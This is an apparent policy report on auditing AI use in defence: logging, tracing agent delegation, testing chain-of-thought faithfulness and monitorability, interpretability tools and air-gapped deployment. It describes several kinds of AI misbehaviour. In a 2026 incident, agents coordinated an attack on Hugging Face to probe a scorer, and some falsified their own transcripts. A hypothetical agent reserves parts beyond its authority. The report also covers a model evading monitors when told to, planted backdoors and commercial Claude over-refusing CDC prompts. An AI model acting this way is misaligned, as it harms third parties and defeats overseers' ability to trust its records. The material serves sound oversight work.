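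Exact replay is probably not worthwhile for most inquiries. The reviewer of the port summary mostly wants to know whether the model tends to count copied reports twice. Running the prompt 100 times and counting the errors would show this, whereas reproducing one answer exactly would not. If 30 of the 100 summaries report two sightings, the fault is common and worth fixing. If none do, the original error was rare or depended on something missing from the log. Exact replay is more useful when someone disputes the record itself, for example by claiming that the model never wrote a particular sentence. A match would be strong evidence against that claim, although a mismatch on an ordinary server would prove little.

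Agents are harder to replay because the replay must not resend their messages. The reviewer has to cut the agent off from live systems and supply the recorded result of each tool call. If the agent makes a different call, there is no recorded result for it, and the replay no longer reproduces the original run.

### Agents and delegated authority

One instruction to an agent can set off many actions by several programs. Suppose an officer asks an agent where to find spare axles for a lorry. The agent starts a second agent to search stock records and a third to write to depots, and one depot reserves four axles that nobody ordered. The depot's log shows a message from an account called "svc-logistics-04", which the reviewer has to trace back to a person.

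How easy that is depends on whose identity the agents used. If they acted under the officer's own login, the log will look as if the officer wrote to the depot. If they used a shared service account, which programs use to act for people, the log doesn't show which of its users was responsible. It is better to give each agent its own identity and record separately whom it is acting for. RFC 8693, an internet standard for access tokens, already has a field for this, so the main obstacle is that older systems do not read it.

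The record should also show what authority the officer passed on, and for how long. The search agent only needed to read stock records, and only the messaging agent needed permission to send anything. If the officer had authorised neither messages nor reservations, the system should have blocked the third agent, and the log should at least show that the agent exceeded its authority.

Linking the records takes one extra field, which holds the number of the record that caused this one:

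| Record | Actor | Action | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | Asks where to find axles | None |
| 2 | Planning agent | Starts a search agent | 1 |
| 3 | Search agent | Finds axles at one depot | 2 |
| 4 | Planning agent | Starts a messaging agent | 3 |
| 5 | Messaging agent | Asks the depot to reserve four | 4 |

A reviewer can start at record 5 and follow the last column back to the officer. Comparing records 1 and 5 shows that a question became a reservation. The reviewer would then look for the reason in the planning agent's prompt and output at record 4.

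The defence guide covers parts of this. DoD expects organisations to limit what service accounts can do. When an AI system exchanges data with a system outside its authorisation boundary, the two need a written agreement on the interaction, partly so that network defenders do not mistake the AI's activity for an attack. The guide's development priorities also include AU-16, which covers coordinating logs between organisations. None of these provisions requires every action to be traceable to a human instruction. Tracing also fails if agents influence one another through an unexpected channel, such as a shared folder, because the system would log the files without identifying them as messages.

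### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

That problem arose on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another set up a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish from the records what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was on contract to METR.

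Their main records were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent run. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and used about $400,000 in computing credits, partly for experiments. OpenAI supplied the credits free.

From these records, Wijk and colleagues could determine that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They could date the first message to July 8 and the start of the attack to July 11, and plot the kinds of message hour by hour. They could also trace delegation. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agent runs they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, directly or through other agents. The sample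 is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but the coordinator's influence clearly extended well beyond the agents it addressed.

They concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The network logs of a conventional system could not have supported a conclusion about motive. Their conclusion depends on what the agents wrote about their plans, and so on how far that writing can be trusted.

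The gaps are just as relevant to anyone designing a log:

- The investigators had to reconstruct timestamps, which may contain small errors.
- A small part of the agents' communication was missing, because some of it took place outside the main board.
- They could not explain why many agents stopped early on July 12.
- Names caused confusion. The agents had chosen their own, and the investigators took one to be the name of a project phase until their third visit, when they learned that it belonged to an agent.

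Trustworthy identities and a common clock would have prevented at least two of these problems, and neither is expensive.

Some of the records were also false. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to doctor them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made the record show, in places, a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries. The remedy is to have a separate program, which the agent cannot influence, record each command as the system executes it.

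The victim's logs offer a check on the agents' transcripts. According to *The Hugging Face Incident, Part Two* (2026), a commentary on the case, Hugging Face's own forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its records. Those records would show what reached its systems even if the transcripts were inaccurate, though they probably wouldn't show why the agents acted as they did.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader quoted a footnote with an example. An agent in the incident had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The AI that analysed the transcript failed to state clearly that this was deceptive, and a second AI, asked to check, suggested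 that the first might have exaggerated. The investigators found no evidence that either had deliberately played the matter down. Other readers objected that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to a short period and could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigation is still the best public example of reconstructing what a large group of agents did, but a defence reviewer might lack its advantages. The agents wrote in more or less readable English, the company had kept their reasoning, and three specialists had privileged access and a large budget. To investigate a similar incident on a classified network, an agency would need people with the same skills and the right clearances.

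### The costs of keeping and reading logs

A log that contains prompts and documents is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in it. If one analyst in a thousand pastes in a Top Secret paragraph, the whole log needs Top Secret handling until somebody finds and removes that paragraph. A collection of material can also reveal more than any single item, and DoD's guide tells teams to plan for this aggregation risk. For example, a year of questions about one port would show an adversary what the analysts suspect and what they do not know. Few people can read such a log, and the vendor's engineers, who may be best placed to explain a fault, often cannot. Getting the log to them from an isolated network is harder still.

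An agency can restrict access to the logged text more tightly by storing it separately from times, user accounts, version hashes and record links. Auditors can then answer many questions, such as which model version was running on a given day, without seeing the text. But account names and times can also be classified, so the agency has to split the log according to the classification rules and not just the file format.

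Prompt logs also record in detail how people work, including what an analyst did not understand, how often they asked for help and perhaps which orders they doubted. Users of US military networks have to accept a notice that the government may monitor what they do, so they have little legal expectation of privacy. The stronger, practical objection is that if managers use the log to judge performance, analysts may stop asking naive questions or move them to tools that nobody logs. An agency could restrict access to the prompt text to named investigators with a stated reason, and log every time one of them opens it. Similarly, AU-14 requires agencies to consult lawyers about how they record sessions.

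A single retention period for the whole log will be wrong for some of it. Federal agencies must keep records documenting their decisions for the periods set in approved schedules, and Vought notes that the security minimum does not replace those schedules. If an officer acted on the port summary, the agency might have to keep the summary, and perhaps the prompt, for much longer than a year. But personal information is a reason to delete promptly. The system could tag outputs that feed into a decision and keep those longer, but that again depends on somebody recording the decision.

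Reviewers' time is the hardest resource to reduce. The 10,000 users in the storage example make 200,000 requests a day. At three minutes per request, a reviewer could read 160 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take 1,250 reviewers. A random 1% sample would take 12 or 13. If the model makes a particular error once in every thousand requests, that sample would contain about two examples a day, and the reviewers would have to recognise them without reading the source documents at length.

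Agencies already struggle to staff ordinary logging. GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the top logging level under M-21-31, and lack of staff was one of the main obstacles, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). An adversary can make the shortage worse, and DoD warns of attackers who flood an AI system with queries to drive up the cost of monitoring it.

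Automated screening is the obvious response, and the August 2026 logging guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) allows it with conditions. As Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports, agencies should treat an AI's conclusions from a log as derived data, keep them linked to the original record and have people review consequential actions. CISA wrote this for civilian agencies and security logs, but it would also suit the port summary. An AI could flag every summary whose number of sources looks doubtful, and a person would then open the reports. The misleading analyses in the OpenAI case are a good reason for people to also check a sample of the summaries the AI did not flag.

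## What a model's reasoning and internals can show an auditor

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. For the port summary, this might be a page in which the model lists the reports, picks out those that mention missile parts and decides the order of the paragraphs. A reviewer can read it without special tools, so it is the obvious place to look for why one sighting became two in the summary.

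A model's chain of thought is part of its output, and nothing ensures that it mentions what determined the answer. For better evidence, a reviewer has to compare the reasoning with the model's behaviour over many cases, or examine the model's activations and weights.

### Testing the reasoning with hints

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. Many tests of this use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a judge (often another model) checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counts only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer:

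faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning admits the hint) / (all switches)

If 500 hinted questions produce 100 switches, and the reasoning admits the hint in 40 of them, the score is 40%.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found scores of only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the score better than model size did.

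Models mentioned some hints in their reasoning much less often than others. When a model had switched its answer to agree with someone's stated opinion, its reasoning mentioned the opinion only 53.9% of the time. An analyst who types "we think the parts are in the fish-processing plant" gives this kind of hint, and on Young's figures the reasoning would not mention it in nearly half of the cases where it changed the model's answer.

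These percentages are uncertain because they depend on the classification method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switches gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A vendor could raise its score by choosing a lenient judge, and a small gap between two vendors' scores means little unless the same judge scored both.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. The reasoning alone acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, the answer alone in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%, which leaves about 32% where both did. A reviewer with the full reasoning would therefore have learned of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for one with only the answer. Many vendors withhold the raw reasoning, so access to it could matter more to an agency than the choice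 of model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* fairly objects to the hint test on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any written account is shorter than the computation behind it, so it can leave out one factor without misreporting the others.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer sees the model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

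(A with − A without) / (1 − A without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors, a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. Mayne and colleagues used other language models as observers on 7,000 pairs of cases and measured gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations carry some information that an outsider cannot work out from the answer.

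However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

The tool's explanation for ranking the fish-processing plant first would fail this test, because nobody reading it would predict that a new name could change the ranking. But both kinds of test measure tendencies over many cases, so neither can verify an individual chain of thought in a reviewer's log.

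### Monitoring and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also monitor the chain of thought by having a person or a second model read it for signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well such a reader can tell what the model did. It differs from faithfulness, so oversight requires separate evidence for each (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). For example, a chain of thought could misreport why an agent chose a file and still reveal that the agent planned to delete it.

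Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions:

- the model writes out its reasoning, and has to do so for complex tasks
- people can read the text
- the text reflects the model's actual computation
- the monitor catches harmful behaviour
- reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions alone

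They proposed an indicator for each of the five conditions and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, but no developer had reported all five. The developers also use different tests, so a buyer cannot compare their figures directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had Astra perform tasks while a second model tried to work out what Astra had done from its reasoning, its actions or both. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the relevant evidence, and sometimes wrote almost none. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length. The gap did not close in one set of health questions, because a change the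 testers made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

OpenAI also tested how far the model can control its own reasoning. Testers asked models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control how it writes its reasoning could in principle also keep information out of it, and when testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes did.

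In similar findings before release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra could solve competition maths problems without any written reasoning at a difficulty it rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. On long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, which could undermine the monitoring the institute plans to base on them. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

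None of this shows that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI reports that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol did, that it is easier to monitor from its actions alone, and that it apparently cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These are OpenAI's own findings, but a company with something to conceal would be unlikely to have published the rest of the card.

The trend may extend beyond one company. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although the reasoning remained legible. Media reports said Astra used a "looped" design, which repeats some of the internal computation and so lets a model do more before it writes anything. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this, and is fairly sure that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts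 told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further.

An agency's log of a model's reasoning can therefore become less useful when the vendor updates the model, even if the logging software works perfectly. The hint and monitoring tests need to be repeated for each version.

### Citations to source documents

A citation links a sentence in the output to a document passage offered as support. This is a weaker claim than a chain of thought implies, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. Software can confirm that quoted words appear in the logged document, but a person must then judge whether the passage supports the sentence.

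Testers can measure how well an AI system's citations support its sentences. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Today's systems are probably much better, but an agency could repeat the measurement on its own reports with little effort.

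The port summary would be a hard case for this check. The sentence about two sources cites two reports, and both mention the sighting, so each citation passes on its own. A reviewer would find the error only by reading far enough into the second report to see that it repeats the first. In the site ranking, the citations to lorries and a fence were accurate, but the name that decided the ranking had no citation. Citations can help an auditor check whether a claim is true, but they are poor evidence of what influenced the model.

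### Tools that read activations and weights

After the Astra results, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Its research directions include monitoring activations, the values the model computes while it processes a request.

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation h from one layer and estimates whether some property is present:

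p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. Engineers work out both from labelled examples.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model's activations register that one report copies another. Engineers feed it pairs of reports, half copied and half independent, and record the activation at the end of each pair. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. The average is (2, 1, 0) for copied pairs and (0, 1, 1) for independent ones. A simple choice for w is the difference between the averages, (2, 0, −1). Setting b to −1.5 puts the midpoint between the averages at exactly 0.5. For the two port reports, h is (1.5, 0.8, 0.2), so

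w · h + b = 3.0 + 0 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.3

and p = σ(1.3) ≈ 0.79. The probe suggests that the activations did carry the information that one report copied the other, and that the error arose later, during the writing. A value near zero would point to a failure in reading the reports.

A probe can learn the wrong property. If the copied reports in the training set happened to be shorter, it may just detect length. High accuracy on the training examples is very little evidence that the probe works, because with 8,192 numbers per activation and only 300 examples, a linear rule can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. Auditors need a separate set of examples for testing, and a new probe whenever the weights change.

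**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe only looks for what its makers thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list that it learns without labels:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises

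L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "repeated passage". The name is a guess based on those examples, and the feature may respond to other things that nobody looked at. The features may also not include the concept the auditor needs, and the reconstruction loses some information.

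**The logit lens.** The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger proposed in 2020, takes the step that scores possible next tokens after the last layer and applies it to an earlier one:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, norm rescales it, U is the model's table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. If the name of the distant province appeared near the top while the model was processing the fish plant, that would give an investigator a good clue to the confusion. The method fails when a layer holds information in a form that U cannot decode, and a list of single tokens is open to many interpretations.

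**Activation oracles.** An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor could supply the activations from the site ranking and ask, in English, what the model associates with the plant. Activation oracles are the easiest of these tools to use, but also the easiest to trust by mistake, because they can give fluent answers that have no basis in the activations.

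**Comparison with a base model.** When an auditor has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, they can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each table of weights, the difference ΔW is a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ gives the size of a pattern, and u and v give its direction. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest pattern, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the new behaviour there. The comparison cannot reveal a fault that the base model already had, and it may miss a behaviour spread over many patterns.

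### How well the tools have performed

Probes have the best record on questions defined in advance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence, partly because the test scenarios were fairly simple.

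Sparse autoencoders have done worse than their early promise suggested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to the other methods brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported in the same year that ordinary probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts. Both studies tested for known targets, which favours probes. Autoencoders might still help find problems nobody had thought to label, but that is harder to measure.

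The longest government effort in this area was TrojAI, a programme to find backdoor triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Research teams received sets of clean and tampered models and built detectors, which testers then scored on models they had kept back. The programme's final report, from 2026, covers two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of tampering, and trigger inversion searches for an input that abruptly changes what the model does.

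TrojAI also drew attention to "natural" trojans, which are inputs that make a clean model fail much as a planted trigger would. These are real weaknesses, but nobody planted them, so an official who acts on a detector's finding could wrongly accuse a supplier. The results also transfer poorly to the models on defence networks, because a weight-analysis detector has to be trained on many similar models labelled as clean or tampered, and nobody has hundreds of versions of Astra labelled this way.

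Comparing models to find hidden behaviours has had mixed results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour that they were trained to resist disclosing. Keeping the largest pattern in the weights worked substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from sample conversations. An auditor rarely knows how a suspected behaviour got into a model, so a test that found nothing would be hard to interpret.

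The same work also tested adversarial decoding, which compares the suspect model's next-token scores with those of a reference and amplifies the differences. This can expose words that have become slightly more likely in the suspect model but that it almost never writes. The method performed about as well as the weight comparison, and it did not require the base model, since a reference with a safety prompt could be used instead.

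All such scores depend partly on the models that researchers plant flaws in. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 between the tool's performance and scores on a general knowledge test. Poor training had damaged some of the models and made the tool look worse than it is.

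Tests on models with planted quirks can also overstate how well a tool would find flaws that arose in ordinary training, because some training methods make the planted quirk easier to detect. Wang and colleagues averaged the difference between each altered model's activations and the base model's over 10,000 web passages, then decoded the average into words. For some training methods, the decoded words included ones about the quirk, even though the passages had nothing to do with it.

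### What an authorising official could accept

A detector with known error rates is the best evidence that these tools can offer an authorising official, because someone else can repeat the measurement. Suppose a probe flags summaries that count a copied report as a second source, catching 95% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. On the platform from the previous section, with 200,000 requests a day and one such error in every thousand, it would produce:

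- 190 of the 200 faulty summaries
- 1,998 false alarms among the 199,800 sound ones

Reviewers would find 190 errors by reading the 2,200 or so flagged summaries, whereas a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The probe would therefore be very useful for deciding what to read. Only about 9% of the flags would be correct, so a flag would not be grounds for blaming an analyst.

Testers have to measure the error rates on material like the agency's own. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 sound summaries, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, but only for summaries of that sort. An official should ask who labelled the examples, whether they included hard cases, and which version of the model the testers used.

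A causal account goes further, because it involves changing something inside the model and seeing what happens. In the site ranking, an investigator could run the reports once with the misleading name and once with a neutral one, then copy the activations for the name from the second run into the first. Say the plant scores 8 with the misleading name, 3 with the neutral name, and 4 after the copying. The copied activations then account for

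(8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 80%

of the effect of the name. This is strong evidence about where the confusion entered, but for that set of reports only. The remaining 20% came by some other route, and another prompt might use different parts of the model. An official could accept such an account as an explanation of an incident, and as a reason to test more names, but not as proof that a repair has worked.

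A vendor might submit an explanation with no way to check it, such as a diagram of features labelled "source reliability" and "caution", or a paragraph from an activation oracle. The official could ask what result would have shown the explanation to be wrong, and whether anyone tested for it. If nobody did, the explanation may still give testers useful ideas, but it should not count towards authorisation.

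### Whether to fund interpretability or require it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for interpretability as a national-security tool. Understanding a model's internals better could help the government remove outdated facts or memorised secrets from it and block prompts that break its safeguards. The memo cites a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt systems that fail unpredictably. It also cites company estimates that reliably understanding model internals could take 5 to 10 years. Models that match people at most tasks may arrive sooner.

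The memo recommends that the government fund basic research, sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to test high-stakes systems, and favour interpretable models when it buys AI. The research agreements seem especially useful for defence, because a commercial laboratory has no classified reports from which to build a probe for copied intelligence, and little commercial reason to build one.

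Sceptics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that anyone can reduce systems as complex as foundation models to mechanisms people understand. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders support them somewhat, but the success of simple probes suggests that useful measurements do not require full understanding. The memo mentions this scepticism only briefly.

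Even someone who rejects the sceptics' view could oppose a requirement now. If the department insisted on an account of each model's internal reasoning, vendors would supply one, but officials could not tell a good account from one that only looked good. The third proposal, that buyers count poor understanding of a model against it, has the same weakness. It needs a ranking of how interpretable models are, and a contracting officer would have to make up the number, since the Federation of American Scientists concedes that defining such a ranking is difficult and that standard metrics may be premature.

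The case for funding is therefore much stronger than the case for a general requirement. A narrower rule would already be workable. A vendor that claims a tool can detect some behaviour should have to give the buyer the tool's error rates and enough access to repeat the test.

### The access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | On a closed model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
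| Citation check | Output and source documents | Possible |
| Hint test | Many prompts and the raw reasoning | Partly possible if the vendor shows only summaries |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Only with the vendor's help |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large body of text | Only with the vendor's help |
| Logit lens | Activations and the token-scoring table | Only with the vendor's help |
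| Activation oracle | Activations and a second model trained to read them | Only with the vendor's help |
| Weight comparison | Weights of both the model and its base | Only with the vendor's help |
| Adversarial decoding | Next-token scores from the model and a reference | Possible if the interface returns enough scores |

The researchers behind adversarial decoding call it a black-box method, but many commercial interfaces return only text, or scores for a handful of tokens.

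An agency that rents a closed model could negotiate for the raw reasoning first, since it is easy for the vendor to send. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give it to qualified outsiders, including governments, together with relevant details of the architecture. Vendors have reason to be cautious, because rivals could train their own models on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Several developers have still given the evaluation group METR raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may release them for a specific assurance purpose. Anthropic is more wary of sharing architectural details, which it considers likely to leak.

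The agency could ask the vendor to run a probe on the model's activations and return only the score, which would keep the weights private. The vendor would also have to process the labelled examples, which for intelligence reports would require cleared staff and a classified system. The agency would need some assurance that the vendor had run the probe on the model in service. It could mix in cases whose answers it already knew and check the scores against them.

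If a model's weights are published, an agency can run every method in the table except the comparison with a base model, which also requires the base model's weights. The agency could build the probe for copied reports on its own network, have its own analysts label the examples, and keep both the probe and the model version it was built for. It would need staff with the skills to do this, and the model might write worse summaries than the closed one it replaced.

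## Running and checking a model on an isolated network

To use a model on an air-gapped network, an agency's staff have to bring in the model and everything they need to monitor and test it. The agency also has to do checks that the developer does for its commercial customers, who rarely notice them.

### Carrying a model across the gap

Suppose an agency wants to install a new version of the model behind its summarising tool on a Secret network. A one-gigabit-per-second link would transfer a 70-billion-weight model in 19 minutes, but the checks take much longer.

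Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how this isolated product is first delivered. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, a hardware company ships the racks, and staff bring the software in on a portable drive. They also bring the documentation, because they cannot look it up online afterwards.

Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes the procedure for later updates to a smaller, three-server appliance. An engineer downloads the package on a connected laptop, checks a digital signature, copies the files to a USB drive and takes the drive to a machine inside the isolated environment. The engineer then checks the signature again, confirms the version number and starts the upgrade, which copies the new software into a local store before installing it.

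To sign a file, the developer hashes it and transforms the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The agency should bring the public key in by a different route from the package, since an attacker who replaced both could make a tampered package pass the check.

A plain checksum gives weaker protection because an attacker can replace it along with the file. Google's overview allows either SHA-256 or MD5 checksums. MD5 is a poor choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

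| Step | What happens | Who holds the weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer signs the package and may encrypt a closed model's weights | Developer holds everything |
| Checks outside | Staff verify the signature and scan for malware | Agency has a copy of the package and the public key |
| Transfer | A drive or one-way gateway takes the package inside | Agency's transfer staff have the package |
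| Installation | Staff verify the package again and load the model | Agency holds an open model outright; sealed hardware guards the key to an encrypted one |
| Acceptance | Analysts test the model before anyone else uses it | Agency also holds the keys to its own prompts, documents and logs |
| Update | Staff repeat the procedure | Agency keeps the old version if the licence allows |

In a vendor-run classified cloud, the vendor's cleared staff do most of this work and the vendor keeps the weights throughout.

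Google's update instructions do not mention malware scanning or gateways, which the agency would arrange itself. Some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when software opens the file, so an agency should prefer a format that holds only numbers. If the developer has encrypted the weights, they look like random data to a scanner, so the agency can scan the programs around them but has to trust the signature for the weights themselves. A one-way gateway has a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so no secrets can leak back through it. A drive is cheaper, but somebody has to make sure it never leaves the building with classified files on it.

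Developers can protect closed weights on a customer's premises with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's administrators. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says this protects Google's Gemini from tampering and keeps the customer's prompts private. The weights can load only after the machine proves that it is running approved software and a key service then releases the decryption key. A connected machine can use a remote key service, but an isolated network needs one inside it. Whoever controls that service decides whether the model starts, so an authorising official should know who that is.

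Acceptance tests should begin with a check of the installation. The developer can supply a few hundred unclassified prompts and its own copy's scores on them. If the copy on the isolated network scores noticeably worse, the likely cause is the hardware, the settings or a compressed version of the weights. Google's appliance upgrade also replaces the operating system, the storage software and the network switch's software, so a change in the summaries after an upgrade might not come from the model.

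### What the developer can no longer do

The department's dispute with Anthropic produced good public evidence that a developer has little control over a model on these networks. In March 2026 Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no kill switch, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

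The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on August 27. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a deployed model, or read the department's prompts. This evidence came from an Anthropic executive, but the department did not rebut it, and by late March Michael had stopped claiming that the company could interfere with a running model.

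The department argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. The judge found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning this, and observed that many software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. A separate case in the District of Columbia was still undecided in September. An air gap prevents the developer from controlling a model while it runs, but the developer can still influence the next version, so the agency's tests of each delivery matter more than the air gap.

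The table shows what an agency loses and how it can compensate. The staff estimate is for the platform in the earlier logging example, which receives 200,000 requests a day.

| Lost without a connection | Local substitute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's misuse monitoring | A classifier that scores requests, and people who read the flags | One processor for a small classifier; six or seven cleared reviewers |
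| Remote safety filters | A local filter that can block requests | More processing for every request; staff to release wrongly blocked ones |
| Rapid patches | Return to the old version, or restrict what the new one may do | Storage, a spare server and an engineer on call |
| Outside evaluation services | Test software and a grading model inside the network | Spare processors; cleared analysts to write and mark cases |
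| Revocation | A local off switch and an expiry date for each approval | An official with authority to stop the service at any hour |

The figure for reviewers assumes that the classifier flags one request in 200. That makes 1,000 flags a day, or 50 hours of reading at three minutes each.

**Monitoring and filters.** Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, had local monitoring that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything. Anthropic had no access to the scores. Such scores are useful only if someone at the agency reads them. Local reviewers see only the attacks on their own network, while a developer can spot a new attack used against one customer and protect the rest. An agency can import updated filters with each delivery, but they may be weeks old by then.

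The commercial version of Claude has filters that sometimes intervene in real time, so a good safety result for that version may not apply to an isolated copy without those filters. But filters designed for the public can interfere with government work. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem. On a Secret network, staff might be unable to show the developer a refused prompt.

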